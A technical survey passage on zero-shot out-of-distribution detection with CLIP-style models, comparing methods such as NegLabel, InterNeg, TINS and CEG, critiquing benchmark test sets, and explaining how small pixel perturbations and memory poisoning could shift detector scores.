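NegLabel adds up the softmax probabilities of the ID classes, whereas MCM takes only the largest, so a photograph that fits two listed dog breeds equally well does not get a lower score for it. NegLabel also compares the image with negative labels, which are outside the ID list. In the earlier example with 200 bird species, MCM gave a car a higher score than a sparrow because one bird name stood out slightly. Suppose there is one negative label, "garage", with a cosine of 0.16 with the sparrow and 0.27 with the car. The sparrow's NegLabel score is then almost exactly 1, and the car's is about 0.001.

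NegLabel's average FPR95 on ImageNet-1K is 25.40%, but this depends heavily on the word list. Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, replaced WordNet with a list of common English words, and NegLabel's average FPR95 rose to 48.06%. Most of the increase came from iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, where FPR95 rose from 1.91% to 65.43%. It also rose from 43.56% to 67.75% on Textures, but only from 20.53% to 24.22% on SUN, a collection of scenes. WordNet contains many plant names that a list of common words lacks, such as "dwarf golden chinkapin", and NegLabel's low FPR95 on iNaturalist seems to come largely from having such words available.

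A low cosine similarity between two words also doesn't guarantee that they differ in meaning, so some negative labels may describe ID images. Peng and colleagues correct for this statistically. They treat the whole word list as a mixture in which a share π of the words is close in meaning to some ID class. If *A* is an image's average match (the average of the exponentials in the score) over the whole list, and *A*⁺ is its average match over the words close to ID classes, then its average match over the true negatives is

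$$A^{-} = \frac{A - \pi A^{+}}{1-\pi}$$

Nobody has labelled which words are close to the ID classes, so Peng and colleagues estimate *A*⁺ from slightly altered copies of the class names' features. They set π to 0.5 rather than measuring it. They report an FPR95 of 22.37%, three percentage points lower than NegLabel's.

Chen, Gao and Xu introduced the Conjugated Semantic Pool (CSP) in 2024. It extends NegLabel's vocabulary with labels built from broad categories, which many different kinds of OOD images can match. Its FPR95 is 17.51%. All of these methods are zero-shot because they need a word list but no images.

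### Distances between images and text

CLIP's training never compares two images or two captions, so it doesn't directly control the distance between two text features. NegLabel still chooses its negative labels by their distance from the class names. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. An ImageNet photograph of a triceratops matched the negative label "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, better than it matched "triceratops", so the detector rejected an ID image.

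Their method, InterNeg, compares candidate words with images instead. It averages the features of 16 training images from each ID class *i* to get an image prototype *p*ᵢ. With *t*ᵢ for the text feature of the class name, a candidate word with text feature *t* qualifies only if

$$\cos(t, p_i) < \cos(t_i, p_i) \quad \text{for every ID class } i$$

A candidate word must match the images of each class less well than the class's own name does. InterNeg then keeps the 2,000 words that satisfy this rule by the largest total margin.

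The new selection rule alone lowers FPR95 from 25.40% to 24.12%. The full InterNeg method reaches 14.04%, and nearly all of the remaining gain comes from a second component that creates extra negatives from incoming images. Consistent distances matter more for this component. FPR95 was 19.99% when Xu and colleagues filtered the extra negatives by distances within one kind of feature.

InterNeg uses 16,000 ID images with the ImageNet classes. Xu and colleagues call it zero-shot because it doesn't train a model on ID data. The survey by Miyai and colleagues classes a method as few-shot if it uses even a few ID images as a reference, so by that definition InterNeg is few-shot.

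#### The modality gap

Image features and text features also lie in separate parts of CLIP's space, a separation known as the modality gap. *Respecting Modality Gap* argues that this makes class names poor stand-ins for classes. The argument starts from the vector that would represent a class best if labelled images were available. That vector, *w*\*, is a weighted combination of image features, so it lies in the space *V* that the image features span. A text feature *t* may lie partly outside *V*. If both vectors have length 1, then

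$$\lVert t - w^* \rVert^2 \;\ge\; 2\left(1 - \lVert P_V(t) \rVert\right)$$

where *P*_V(*t*) is the part of *t* inside *V*. For example, if that part has length 0.8, the squared distance is at least 0.4, whatever the prompt's wording contributes within *V*.

This bound is weaker evidence than it looks. CLIP-B/16's features have 512 dimensions, so 512 linearly independent image features span the whole space, which puts every text feature inside *V* and makes the bound zero. Even when part of a text feature lies outside *V*, that part is at right angles to every image feature and adds nothing to the text feature's dot products with them. Text features may still point in the wrong direction within *V*, which the theorem doesn't measure.

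The same paper's experiments are more convincing. Its detector uses the text features of the ID names and negative labels as starting prototypes, then gradually moves them as images arrive. An image with a NegLabel score of at least 0.95 counts as ID and adjusts the ID prototypes, while one with a score of at most 0.05 counts as OOD and adjusts the negative-label prototypes. Images in between change nothing. The detector relies on CLIP's predictions instead of human labels, and the adjustments become smaller as more images come in. Its FPR95 was 12.79%, about half of NegLabel's 25.40%.

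This method learns from the ID images among those it is testing, but needs no separate set of ID images. Whether that counts as using ID images "at test time" is open to interpretation, and the survey's definition predates most such detectors.

CLASP, the medical detector from November 2026, uses features from intermediate layers of the image encoder as well as the final one. It isn't strictly zero-shot either. Islam and colleagues tested it on medical images, so its results aren't comparable with those of ImageNet detectors.

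### Learning from incoming images

A fixed list of negative labels may not cover the OOD images a detector encounters. Adaptive detectors fill the gaps with images they have already judged to be OOD. AdaNeg, from 2024, stores the features of these images in memory under the negative labels they match. It then uses the stored features as additional negatives and combines the resulting score with NegLabel's.

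TINS goes further by turning each suspicious image into a new negative label. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *TINS*, use the following procedure:

1. Choose 2,000 ordinary negative labels from WordNet, using image prototypes made from 16 training images per ID class.
2. Score each incoming image. If the score is below 0.3, treat the image as probably OOD.
3. Find an invented word that describes this image. The method puts an adjustable vector in place of the last word in "a photo of ⟨word⟩" and improves it over 30 steps.
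4. Discard the result if it matches the images of any ID class at least as well as that class's real name does.
5. Store the remaining results, up to 2,000 of them, and score the image again with the updated collection.

The third step minimises a loss with two parts. With *v* for the image's feature, *t* for the text feature of the phrase with the invented word, and *p*ᵢ for the ID prototypes, it is

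$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \cos(t, v) + \frac{0.3}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(1 + \cos(t, p_i)\right)$$

The first part pulls the invented word towards the image, and the sum pushes it away from the ID classes. The sum matters because some images that score below 0.3 are unusual ID images, and a negative label that described one of them well would also lower the scores of other images in its class.

Learning from incoming images without precautions can make detection worse. When Yang and colleagues removed all their safeguards, FPR95 was 44.32%, compared with 25.40% for NegLabel, which uses a fixed list. Scoring the negatives in groups, with a correction for group size, reduced FPR95 to 24.00%. Shuffling the negatives before grouping them reduced it to 9.87%, and adding the push away from the ID classes reduced it to 6.68%. The final component helps when the kind of OOD image changes over time, but it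 made almost no difference on the standard test, where the published result is 6.72%.

DynProto doesn't use text for its prototypes at all. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DynProto*, keep a separate store of suspicious images for each ID class that the classifier assigns them to. They found that OOD images mistaken for the same class tend to look alike. An easy case can therefore help to catch a harder one. The method groups the stored features into clusters and averages each cluster to get an OOD prototype. It also averages training images of each ID class to get ID prototypes, and then computes

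$$S_{\text{DynProto}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{\cos(v,p_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{\cos(v,p_i)/\tau} + c\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{\cos(v,o_j)/\tau}}$$

where the *o*ⱼ are the *M* OOD prototypes and *c* is a constant that gives them extra weight. This is NegLabel's share with images in place of words, so it also works with image models that have no text encoder. At the start, when the stores are nearly empty, MCM decides which images to collect.

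Both TINS and DynProto use ID training images, so neither is zero-shot under the survey's definition.

#### What the stream of images can do to the score

An adaptive detector gives the same image different scores depending on which images came before it. Yang and colleagues tested several image orders. Average FPR95 was 9.60% when OOD images from the four test sets arrived one set after another, 3.55% when all the ID images came first, and 5.57% when all the OOD images came first.

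The proportion of OOD images had a larger effect. TINS accepted 2.47% of the SUN images when the test had equal numbers of ImageNet and SUN images, and 12.22% when it had 50 ImageNet images for every SUN image. A detector that learns from outliers has less to learn from when they are rare, as they are in many real applications. Each of these results also uses one threshold for the whole test, chosen after all the images have been scored. An operator must set the threshold in advance, even though the scores will shift as the memory fills.

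If a detector learns during use, an attacker can not only alter the image under test but also send earlier images to change the detector's memory. The attacker could submit images that score as OOD but resemble a listed class, so that the resulting negatives lower the scores of real members of that class. Against the detector that moves its ID prototypes, an attacker could alter OOD images until they score above 0.95, which would pull the prototypes towards them. DynProto's stores discard their oldest entries when full, so an attacker could replace the ordinary entries by submitting many chosen images.

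TINS discards negatives that match an ID class too well, which would block the crudest version of the first attack. However, this rule is meant to catch accidental errors, and an attacker who knew it could look for images that barely pass it. The TINS experiments vary the order and mix of ordinary images but don't include an attacker.

### Results on the same test sets

The table gives average results, in percent, with ImageNet-1K as the ID dataset and iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures as the OOD datasets. All the detectors use a CLIP B/16 model. The figures come from the comparison tables of Yang and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, Peng and colleagues, and *Respecting Modality Gap*.

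| Detector | What it uses besides the class names | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOC | Trained name generator | 85.19 | 81.79 |
| MCM | Nothing | 43.93 | 90.82 |
| GL-MCM | Nothing | 35.06 | 90.90 |
| CLIPN | Second text encoder trained on captioned images | 31.10 | 93.10 |
| NegLabel | Word list | 25.40 | 94.21 |
| NegLabel with Peng and colleagues' correction | Word list | 22.37 | 94.52 |
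| AdaNeg with NegLabel | Word list, incoming images | 18.92 | 96.66 |
| CSP | Word list | 17.51 | 95.76 |
| InterNeg | Word list, incoming images, 16 ID images per class | 14.04 | 97.43 |
| Prototypes from *Respecting Modality Gap* | Word list, incoming images | 12.79 | 97.75 |
| TINS | Word list, incoming images, 16 ID images per class | 6.72 | 98.51 |

Among the detectors that use no task images except the one they are scoring, CSP has the lowest FPR95, at 17.51%. It accepts about 40% as many OOD images as MCM does. Other detectors reduce the FPR95 to as low as 6.72% by also using incoming images, and TINS uses a sample of ID images as well.

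The test conditions are similar but not identical. MCM's figure is about a point higher than the one Ming and colleagues published, and CLIPN uses a different version of CLIP. Yang and colleagues chose several of TINS's settings, including the cutoff of 0.3, using results on these same four test sets, which may make its figure somewhat optimistic. However, TINS still did better than InterNeg when they kept the main settings for other ID datasets. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs of the same classes, FPR95 was 8.05% for TINS and 13.55% for InterNeg.

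The table omits DynProto because its published gain is hard to compare with the scores listed there. Wu and colleagues report that it lowers FPR95 by 11.60 points and raises AUROC by 4.70 points over the strongest competitor on their ImageNet test. AUROC can't exceed 100%, so that competitor scored at most 95.30%, below CSP and all the adaptive detectors in the table. Either their competitors were weaker, or their average includes more difficult images, since they also test on two harder collections, NINCO and SSB-hard.

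The detectors rank differently on those harder collections, whose OOD classes are closer to the ImageNet classes. Averaged over the two collections, FPR95 is 52.86% for the prototype method from *Respecting Modality Gap*, 57.88% for TINS and 79.02% for MCM.

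## What do iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures measure?

Most published results for zero-shot detectors with ImageNet-1K as ID come from the same four OOD test sets. Huang and Li (2021) introduced these sets in *MOS* because earlier tests mostly used tiny images and few classes, as in CIFAR, and they doubted that the results would carry over to larger tasks. When they scored a conventional classifier by maximum softmax probability, its FPR95 rose from 17.34% with 50 ImageNet classes to 76.94% with all 1,000.

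The iNaturalist, SUN and Places test sets contain images from existing collections, in categories chosen by hand because ImageNet-1K does not list them. The Textures test set is an entire existing collection.

| Test set | Original collection | What Huang and Li kept | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 859,000 photographs of over 5,000 plant and animal species | 110 plant species | 10,000 |
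| SUN | 130,519 photographs of scenes in 397 categories | 50 nature-related categories, such as forest and iceberg | 10,000 |
| Places | Places365, another collection of scenes | 50 categories | 10,000 |
| Textures | 5,640 images of 47 surface patterns | Everything | 5,640 |

iNaturalist tests whether a detector rejects unfamiliar plants, including the raspberry and the common dandelion. ImageNet-1K has hundreds of animal classes but few plants, so a selection of animals would probably have been much harder. SUN and Places test images whose subject is a place rather than an object. Textures tests surfaces, such as striped or honeycombed ones, which often fill the whole picture. A detector could do well on all four sets and still be unable to tell a listed breed of dog from an unlisted one.

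All four sets consist of natural images that nobody altered to mislead a detector. A low FPR95 on them is therefore no evidence that a detector resists attacks, although the sets can serve as a baseline for comparison with attacked images.

### MCM's results on the four sets

MCM is nearly perfect on some small tasks. With the car models of Stanford Cars as the ID classes, Ming and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 0.08%, or about eight mistakes in 10,000 OOD images. This test is easy because a photograph of a plant or a forest looks nothing like the listed cars.

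The ImageNet-1K task is much harder. Average FPR95 is 42.74% and average AUROC 90.77%, but both vary greatly between the four test sets. The table gives FPR95 in percent for MCM with two sizes of CLIP, and for the detector that Huang and Li introduced with the test sets.

| Test set | MCM, CLIP-B/16 | MCM, CLIP-L/14 | Huang and Li's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 30.91 | 28.38 | 9.28 |
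| SUN | 37.59 | 29.00 | 40.63 |
| Places | 44.69 | 35.42 | 49.54 |
| Textures | 57.77 | 59.88 | 60.43 |
| Average | 42.74 | 38.17 | 39.97 |

The larger CLIP model accepts far fewer scenes but slightly more textures, which the average hides.

MOS, Huang and Li's detector, needs training on ID images. It divides the thousand classes into eight groups, such as animals and artifacts, and adds a class called "others" to each group. An image that gets a high probability of "others" in every group counts as OOD. MOS's average over the four sets is slightly better than that of MCM with CLIP-B/16, but only because of iNaturalist. MCM does better on SUN, Places and Textures without any training for the task.

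### A reproduction that disagreed on iNaturalist

Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues (2023) could not reproduce MCM's result on iNaturalist in *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. With CLIP-B/16, their FPR95 on iNaturalist was more than 20 percentage points higher than the original, while their results on SUN and Textures were close to the originals. The pattern was the same with the larger model.

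| Test set | Ming and colleagues, CLIP-B/16 | Adaloglou and colleagues, CLIP-B/16 | Ming and colleagues, CLIP-L/14 | Adaloglou and colleagues, CLIP-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 30.91 | 52.15 | 28.38 | 48.30 |
| SUN | 37.59 | 40.34 | 29.00 | 29.83 |
| Textures | 57.77 | 55.36 | 59.88 | 57.93 |

They attribute the difference to the model weights. They used OpenAI's official weights and write that Ming and colleagues used weights trained on different data, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

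This explanation is probably wrong. Ming and colleagues list Hugging Face addresses that belong to OpenAI's account, and they report similar results with the weights from OpenAI's code. Different training data would also probably have changed the results on all the sets, not just iNaturalist.

The prompts also differed, since Adaloglou and colleagues averaged six prompts for each class. But when Ming and colleagues averaged five of the same six in a separate test with CLIP-L/14, average FPR95 over the four sets fell by about three points. Another possibility is that the two groups chose different class names, since many ImageNet classes have several. A few different names could match plant images more closely without much effect on the scores of scenes or surfaces, though there is no direct evidence that this happened.

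A later test supports the original figure. De la Jara and colleagues reran MCM with CLIP-B/16 and got an average of 42.7% on the four sets. In a separate run, they got 31.9% on iNaturalist. The 52.15% figure is still unexplained.

### Listed objects in the OOD images

Huang and Li selected categories by name, but a photograph often shows more than its category name suggests. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked 400 random images from each of eleven test sets used as OOD data for ImageNet-1K, looking for objects from any of the thousand ImageNet classes, including in the background. They found such objects in 59.5% of the Places images, 25.6% of Textures and 2.5% of iNaturalist. They did not check SUN, but its scenes are similar to those in Places, so it may have the same problem.

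Some of these images come from categories that overlap with an ImageNet class. In Places, "hayfield" overlaps with "hay", and "lagoon" with "seashore". Textures has a "honeycombed" category, and ImageNet has a "honeycomb" class. In other images, a listed object happens to be present, such as a plane in a photograph of the sky or a zebra in the "striped" category. Choosing categories carefully can't remove these images. When other researchers dropped four overlapping categories from Textures, about 20% of the remaining images still showed a listed object.

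The percentages are shares of images. Adaloglou and colleagues left Places out of their comparison with MCM because of this problem, but they wrongly describe the 59.5% as class overlap.

The percentages also depend on a strict definition of OOD, under which no listed object can appear anywhere in the image. ImageNet has a "pole" class, so a photograph of a desert road with a pole beside it counts as ID. A user who cares only about the main subject might reasonably want the detector to reject that photograph.

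### How listed objects distort FPR95

Let *c* be the share of a test set's images that show a listed object. Suppose the detector accepts a share *a* of these images and a share *f* of the images that are truly OOD. The measured false positive rate is then

$$\text{measured FPR} = c\,a + (1-c)\,f$$

A perfect detector would have *f* = 0. If it accepted images with listed objects at the same 95% rate as other ID images, its measured FPR95 would be 56.5% on Places (0.595 × 0.95) and 24.3% on Textures. MCM's FPR95 on Places is lower, at 44.69%, so MCM must reject at least a quarter of the Places images that show a listed object. These rejections improve its measured FPR95.

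We can't tell much from the measured rate on Places about how MCM treats scenes that are truly OOD: *f* is about 22% if MCM accepts 60% of the images with listed objects, but almost zero if it accepts 75% of them. The result on Textures does show that MCM is weak on surfaces, because even if it accepts every image there that shows a listed object, it must also accept 43% of the others to reach 57.77%.

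The problem is worse for the newest detectors. TINS, which learns from incoming images, has an average FPR95 of 6.72% over the four sets, so its rate on Places is at most four times that, or 26.9%. If 59.5% of the Places images show a listed object, TINS must reject more than half of those. When the rate is this low, a further improvement on Places may mean that a detector has learned to recognize the Places collection rather than images that lack a listed object.

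Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the distortion with a conventional image classifier. When they removed the images with listed objects from their Places sample, FPR95 fell by 19.6 percentage points for maximum softmax probability and by 26.3 for the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance was already the better method, and its lead grew by almost seven points.

One of their examples shows why the test penalises better models more. A photograph of a flying fox, a large bat that is not an ImageNet class, has oranges in the background. A strong classifier recognised the oranges, which are an ImageNet class, with high confidence, and this was scored as a mistake. A weaker classifier guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, so its detector rejected the image, which was scored as correct.

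#### The search for duplicate images

De la Jara and colleagues also found a photograph of an igloo that appears in both Places and ImageNet's validation set. The two files differ only in their compression, and 72.9% of their colour values are equal. This is the only duplicate they confirmed, and they did not estimate how many others there are.

They measured how closely the OOD images resemble ImageNet images in general. They put 25 validation images from each of the thousand classes into a gallery and kept another 25 per class as ID test images. Using CLIP-B/16's image features, they found each test image's highest cosine similarity to any gallery image, and did the same for 5,000 images from each of the four OOD sets. They then set a threshold that 95% of the ID test images passed. Between 93.7% and 99.3% of the OOD images also passed, depending on the set.

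This result mainly shows that the similarity measure is a poor detector, not that the test sets are useless. A random score would also let 95% of the OOD images pass. At least 93.7% of iNaturalist images also passed, although Bitterwolf and colleagues found listed objects in only 2.5% of them. MCM uses the same image encoder and rejects about 69% of the iNaturalist images. De la Jara and colleagues say their test does not show that the datasets are impossible to distinguish.

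### NINCO and OpenOOD v1.5

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a cleaner test set called NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects". It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and they inspected every image themselves. To help remember the thousand ImageNet classes, they displayed a classifier's five best guesses beside each image. They removed an image if an object from an ImageNet class was even partly visible, or if they couldn't tell.

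They were equally strict about names. They excluded photographs of the Sumatran orangutan because ImageNet has an "orangutan" class, even though the class's scientific name refers only to the Bornean species. They accepted northern elephant seals as OOD because ImageNet's "sea lion" class does not cover them.

The researchers chose many of NINCO's classes for their difficulty, so it isn't a random sample of the images a detector might receive. A strong conventional detector accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seal images, which it often classified as sea lions, and 84% of the donut images, which it classified as bagels. People can also confuse fur seals with sea lions, but few would mistake a donut for a bagel.

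Along with NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues published 17 sets of simple artificial images, such as the plain black or white ones a broken camera might produce. They suggest counting a detector as failing a set if it accepts more than 10% of the images. Detectors that did well on photographs often failed several sets. CLIP's zero-shot detectors did well on the artificial images but did worse on NINCO than classifiers trained on ImageNet.

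NINCO is also part of OpenOOD v1.5, a standard collection of tests that separates near OOD from far OOD. Near-OOD classes are similar to the ID classes, as wolves are to dogs, while far-OOD images differ more obviously. For ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD sets are NINCO and SSB-hard. SSB-hard's classes were chosen by their distance from ImageNet's classes in the WordNet tree. The far-OOD sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, a varied collection checked by human labellers. OpenOOD v1.5 no longer includes SUN and Places.

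The table gives MCM's FPR95 on these sets, from De la Jara and colleagues, for CLIP, SigLIP2 and PE-Core.

| Test set | Type | CLIP-B/16 | SigLIP2 | PE-Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | Near | 88.7 | 79.2 | 85.3 |
| NINCO | Near | 79.9 | 65.8 | 71.0 |
| iNaturalist | Far | 31.9 | 30.5 | 28.0 |
| Textures | Far | 59.5 | 54.1 | 42.7 |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 43.7 | 30.8 | 28.5 |

Adaloglou and colleagues found that MCM with CLIP-B/16 accepts 83.09% of NINCO images. Objects from the listed classes can't explain this, because NINCO images contain none. A larger model helps only somewhat. The rate was still 71.30% with a version of CLIP whose image encoder has about 21 times as many parameters and which was trained on a larger dataset.

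Near-OOD images are also harder to detect when the class list is short. With the ten classes of ImageNet-10 as ID, Ming and colleagues report an FPR95 of 0.33% on the original four sets but 5.00% on ImageNet-20, which contains similar classes. With ImageNet-20 as ID, the FPR95 is 2.60% on the four sets and 12.91% on ImageNet-10.

OpenOOD v1.5 also has the problem of listed objects. De la Jara and colleagues adopted it partly to avoid known faults in the older sets, but Bitterwolf and colleagues had found listed objects in 41.6% of the images they sampled from its SSB-hard set. A perfect detector would have an FPR95 of about 40% there. The rate for OpenImage-O is much lower, at 4.9%. Another option is ImageNet-OOD, which Liang and colleagues describe as manually curated, with 31,807 images from 637 classes.

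### Rankings on other ID datasets

A clean test set for ImageNet doesn't show which detector will work best on satellite images or handwritten digits. In July 2026, de la Jara and colleagues tested seven detectors with CLIP-B/16 on 17 ID datasets. For most of these datasets, the OOD images came from the ImageNet part of OpenOOD v1.5.

In the table, "softmax" means the maximum softmax probability at CLIP's own scale, and "cosine" means the highest cosine similarity alone. The energy score is computed from the cosine similarities, and the Mahalanobis distance uses class averages of ID images, which CLIP sorted into classes without human labels. All figures are FPR95 in percent.

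| ID dataset | MCM | GL-MCM | NegLabel | Softmax | Cosine | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 61 | 51 | 47 | 68 | 75 | 97 | 96 |
| ImageNet-200 | 34 | 27 | 32 | 36 | 47 | 95 | 84 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 23 | 47 | 2 | 77 | 2 | 21 | 2 |
| Food-101 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 23 | 6 | 50 | 3 |
| Oxford Pets | 8 | 11 | 0 | 34 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 27 | 22 | 24 | 34 | 34 | 95 | 27 |
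| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 98 | 88 | 38 | 98 | 61 | 22 | 0 |
| Textures | 87 | 73 | 51 | 86 | 76 | 83 | 38 |
| Pascal VOC (objects) | 52 | 38 | 20 | 57 | 58 | 93 | 27 |
| Quickdraw (line drawings) | 97 | 96 | 45 | 97 | 40 | 16 | 0 |
| Clipart | 85 | 82 | 37 | 82 | 97 | 100 | 37 |
| Painting | 90 | 83 | 50 | 89 | 99 | 99 | 90 |
| Sketch | 88 | 83 | 42 | 88 | 97 | 99 | 56 |
| Infograph | 87 | 86 | 49 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 81 |
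| CIFAR-10 | 18 | 18 | 36 | 24 | 15 | 70 | 17 |
| CIFAR-100 | 83 | 68 | 89 | 87 | 65 | 78 | 39 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 32 | 32 | 70 | 35 | 24 | 33 | 0 |
| Average without Textures | 55.8 | 52.4 | 36.5 | 63.7 | 51.3 | 68.1 | 34.9 |

The average leaves out Textures because some of the OOD images used with it came from the same collection. Every detector has an FPR95 above 80% on at least one ID dataset, and the detectors' rankings reverse repeatedly across datasets. The Mahalanobis distance has the best average, but it accepts 96% of OOD images when ImageNet-1K is the ID dataset. On satellite images it makes almost no mistakes, while MCM accepts 98% of OOD images. MCM relies on how far an image's best match with a class name stands above its average match, and for satellite images that gap is small.

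Some of the worst figures need caution because De la Jara and colleagues did not remove OOD images that might belong to the listed classes, except in the most obvious case, Textures. When the ID images are drawings or paintings, the test may therefore partly measure whether a detector can tell a photograph of an object from a drawing of it. The two ImageNet versions, the two CIFAR datasets and MNIST have their own OpenOOD tests when used as ID datasets. Five of the seven detectors still exceed 80% in at least one of these tests. The exceptions are the highest cosine, whose worst result is 75%, and GL-MCM, whose worst is 68%.

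#### Negative labels on other tasks

NegLabel, which adds thousands of words from WordNet as negative labels, has the best result on ImageNet-1K and the worst on CIFAR-100 and MNIST. Compared with MCM, it lowers FPR95 by 13.1 points on ImageNet-1K but raises it by 6.8 on CIFAR-100 and by 38.4 on MNIST.

De la Jara and colleagues found that NegLabel selects nearly the same words every time, with between 89.5% and 93.0% of the negative labels matching those for ImageNet. They blame WordNet's coverage rather than the selection procedure, but the overlap could equally mean that the procedure fails to adapt to the task.

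With MNIST, the problem may be that CLIP recognises digits poorly. It classifies only 38.43% of the MNIST images correctly, so a real digit may match some of the thousands of negative labels better than it matches its own class name. Coverage is also an unlikely explanation for MNIST, because its OOD tests include pictures of clothes, animals and vehicles, and WordNet has plenty of words for those.

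#### The same tests with other models

The researchers then compared five of the detectors, leaving out the Mahalanobis distance and NegLabel, on CLIP, SigLIP2 and PE-Core. They used all the images from 18 ID datasets and averaged six drawing and photograph styles into one, which left 13 tasks. The best detector differed between models on seven of them.

On CIFAR-10, for example, the highest cosine was the best detector with CLIP and SigLIP2, but MCM was the best with PE-Core. A newer model can also make a detector much worse. On MNIST, MCM's FPR95 rose from 31.5% with CLIP to 88.9% with SigLIP2, while the highest cosine's FPR95 fell from 23.4% to 10.0%. De la Jara and colleagues therefore recommend retesting detectors whenever the ID data or the model changes, and reporting the worst result as well as the average.

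### Combining scores with CEG

If different tasks need different scores, one solution is to use several at once. De la Jara and colleagues propose the Complementary Evidence Guard (CEG), which can be added to any existing detector:

1. Compute the detector's usual score, a level score based on the highest cosines, and a sharpness score. The last two also use regions of the image.
2. Convert each score into a percentile by comparing it with the scores of 1,000 unlabelled ID images.
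3. Take the lowest of the three percentiles.
4. Accept the image if this number is above a threshold, which the user sets with another 1,000 ID images.

With *U*_B, *U*_L and *U*_S for the percentiles of the base detector, level and sharpness, the combined score is

$$G(x) = \min\{U_B(x),\, U_L(x),\, U_S(x)\}$$

Suppose an image is at the 60th percentile for the base detector, the 1st for level and the 70th for sharpness. The combined score is the lowest of these, 1, so CEG rejects the image. An average would be about 44, which would hide the low score for level. For 95% of ID images to pass, the threshold has to lie between about the 2nd and 5th percentiles, depending on how often the three scores are low for the same images.

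The table gives FPR95 in percent with CLIP-B/16. The balanced average gives equal weight to ImageNet, CIFAR and MNIST.

| ID dataset | MCM | MCM with CEG | NegLabel | NegLabel with CEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 60.0 | 53.9 | 46.2 | 46.0 |
| ImageNet-200 | 32.2 | 28.9 | 29.3 | 26.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.4 | 11.5 | 36.1 | 11.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.4 | 56.8 | 88.7 | 59.4 |
| MNIST | 30.8 | 16.0 | 69.0 | 15.8 |
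| Balanced average | 42.6 | 30.5 | 56.4 | 29.2 |

CEG helps most where the original detector was weakest and does almost nothing for NegLabel on ImageNet-1K. It also makes the choice of detector matter less. Among five detectors that use no word list, the best and worst balanced averages were 29.9 points apart without CEG and 3.3 points apart with it.

The benefit comes from the added information, not just from taking a minimum. MCM's balanced average was 42.6%. It fell to 32.0% with only level added and to 37.5% with only sharpness added, but rose to 54.1% when random noise replaced both. Level probably helps more because MCM ignores it.

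CEG needs ID images to compute the percentiles, so it isn't strictly zero-shot. De la Jara and colleagues also developed it on smaller samples of the same five tasks, which may make these results optimistic. It was less reliable with other models. On ImageNet-1K with SigLIP2, it raised MCM's FPR95 from 52.1% to 58.5%. Across nine models, three detectors and five tasks, it improved 76 of 135 results and worsened 55, in one case by 16 points.

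After seeing some of these failures, the researchers defined a milder version, CEG-P, which weights the original detector's percentile by two thirds and the minimum by one third. It improved 110 of the 135 results and never raised FPR95 by more than about one point, but its average gain was 1.5 points, compared with 5.7 for the full version. Neither version can help when an OOD image scores well on all three measures. When the ID images were photographs of everyday objects, CEG-P made MCM accept two to three percentage points more of the iNaturalist plants on all three models.

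## How can a change of pixels move the score?

Attacks on detectors such as MCM work because the image encoder, the cosines and the formula that turns the cosines into a score are all smooth, except where two classes tie for the best match. An attacker with a copy of the model can therefore compute the gradient of the score with respect to the image's pixels.

Write *g*ᵢ for the rate at which the score changes with pixel value *i*, and *δ*ᵢ for the attacker's change to that value. For small changes,

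$$S(x+\delta) \approx S(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

With a perturbation budget ε, this sum is largest when the attacker moves every value by the full ε, up where *g*ᵢ is positive and down where it is negative. Reversing every direction lowers the score by about the same amount.

An attack can move the score by adding up tiny contributions from many values. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 color values, so each needs to contribute less than half a millionth on average to raise a cosine by 0.07. Random noise of the same strength has far less effect, because about half of its changes move the cosine the wrong way. If all the contributions are the same size, random signs typically leave a net change of about 0.0002, nearly 400 times smaller than 0.07. A detector can therefore tolerate ordinary noise, as Lee and colleagues found for their variant of MCM, and still be easy to attack.

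*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) tested whether having more pixels to change helps the attacker. The test used CIFAR pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, enlarged to 384 by 384 for the model. At a budget of 1/255, changing the small pictures before enlargement lowered AUROC from 97.98% to 93.11%. Changing the enlarged pictures, which have 144 times as many values, lowered it to 41.33%. The detector used the Mahalanobis distance with a fine-tuned image classifier, not CLIP. The enlarged pictures also allow finer patterns, so the number of values may not fully explain the difference.

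In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) computed attacks on ordinary image classifiers and measured how CLIP's features for the same images changed. Although the attacks did not target CLIP, its features shifted measurably even when the pixel changes were small, and shifted further when they were larger. The effect on MCM's score depends on the direction of the shift as well as its size, because the score depends only on the differences between the cosines.

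### How far the feature has to turn

In the earlier example with 100 classes, the OOD image has a cosine of 0.23 with its best class and 0.20 with the other 99, which gives an MCM score of 0.01030. If an attacker raises the best cosine by 0.07 and leaves the others alone, the score becomes 0.01104, the same as the ID image's. Raising the best cosine by about 0.04 is enough to push the score past the threshold of 0.0107.

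Raising the cosine between an image feature and one class name's text feature from 0.23 to 0.30 takes only a small movement in CLIP's feature space. The angle between the two features falls from 76.7 to 72.5 degrees, so it is enough to turn the image feature about four degrees straight towards the text feature.

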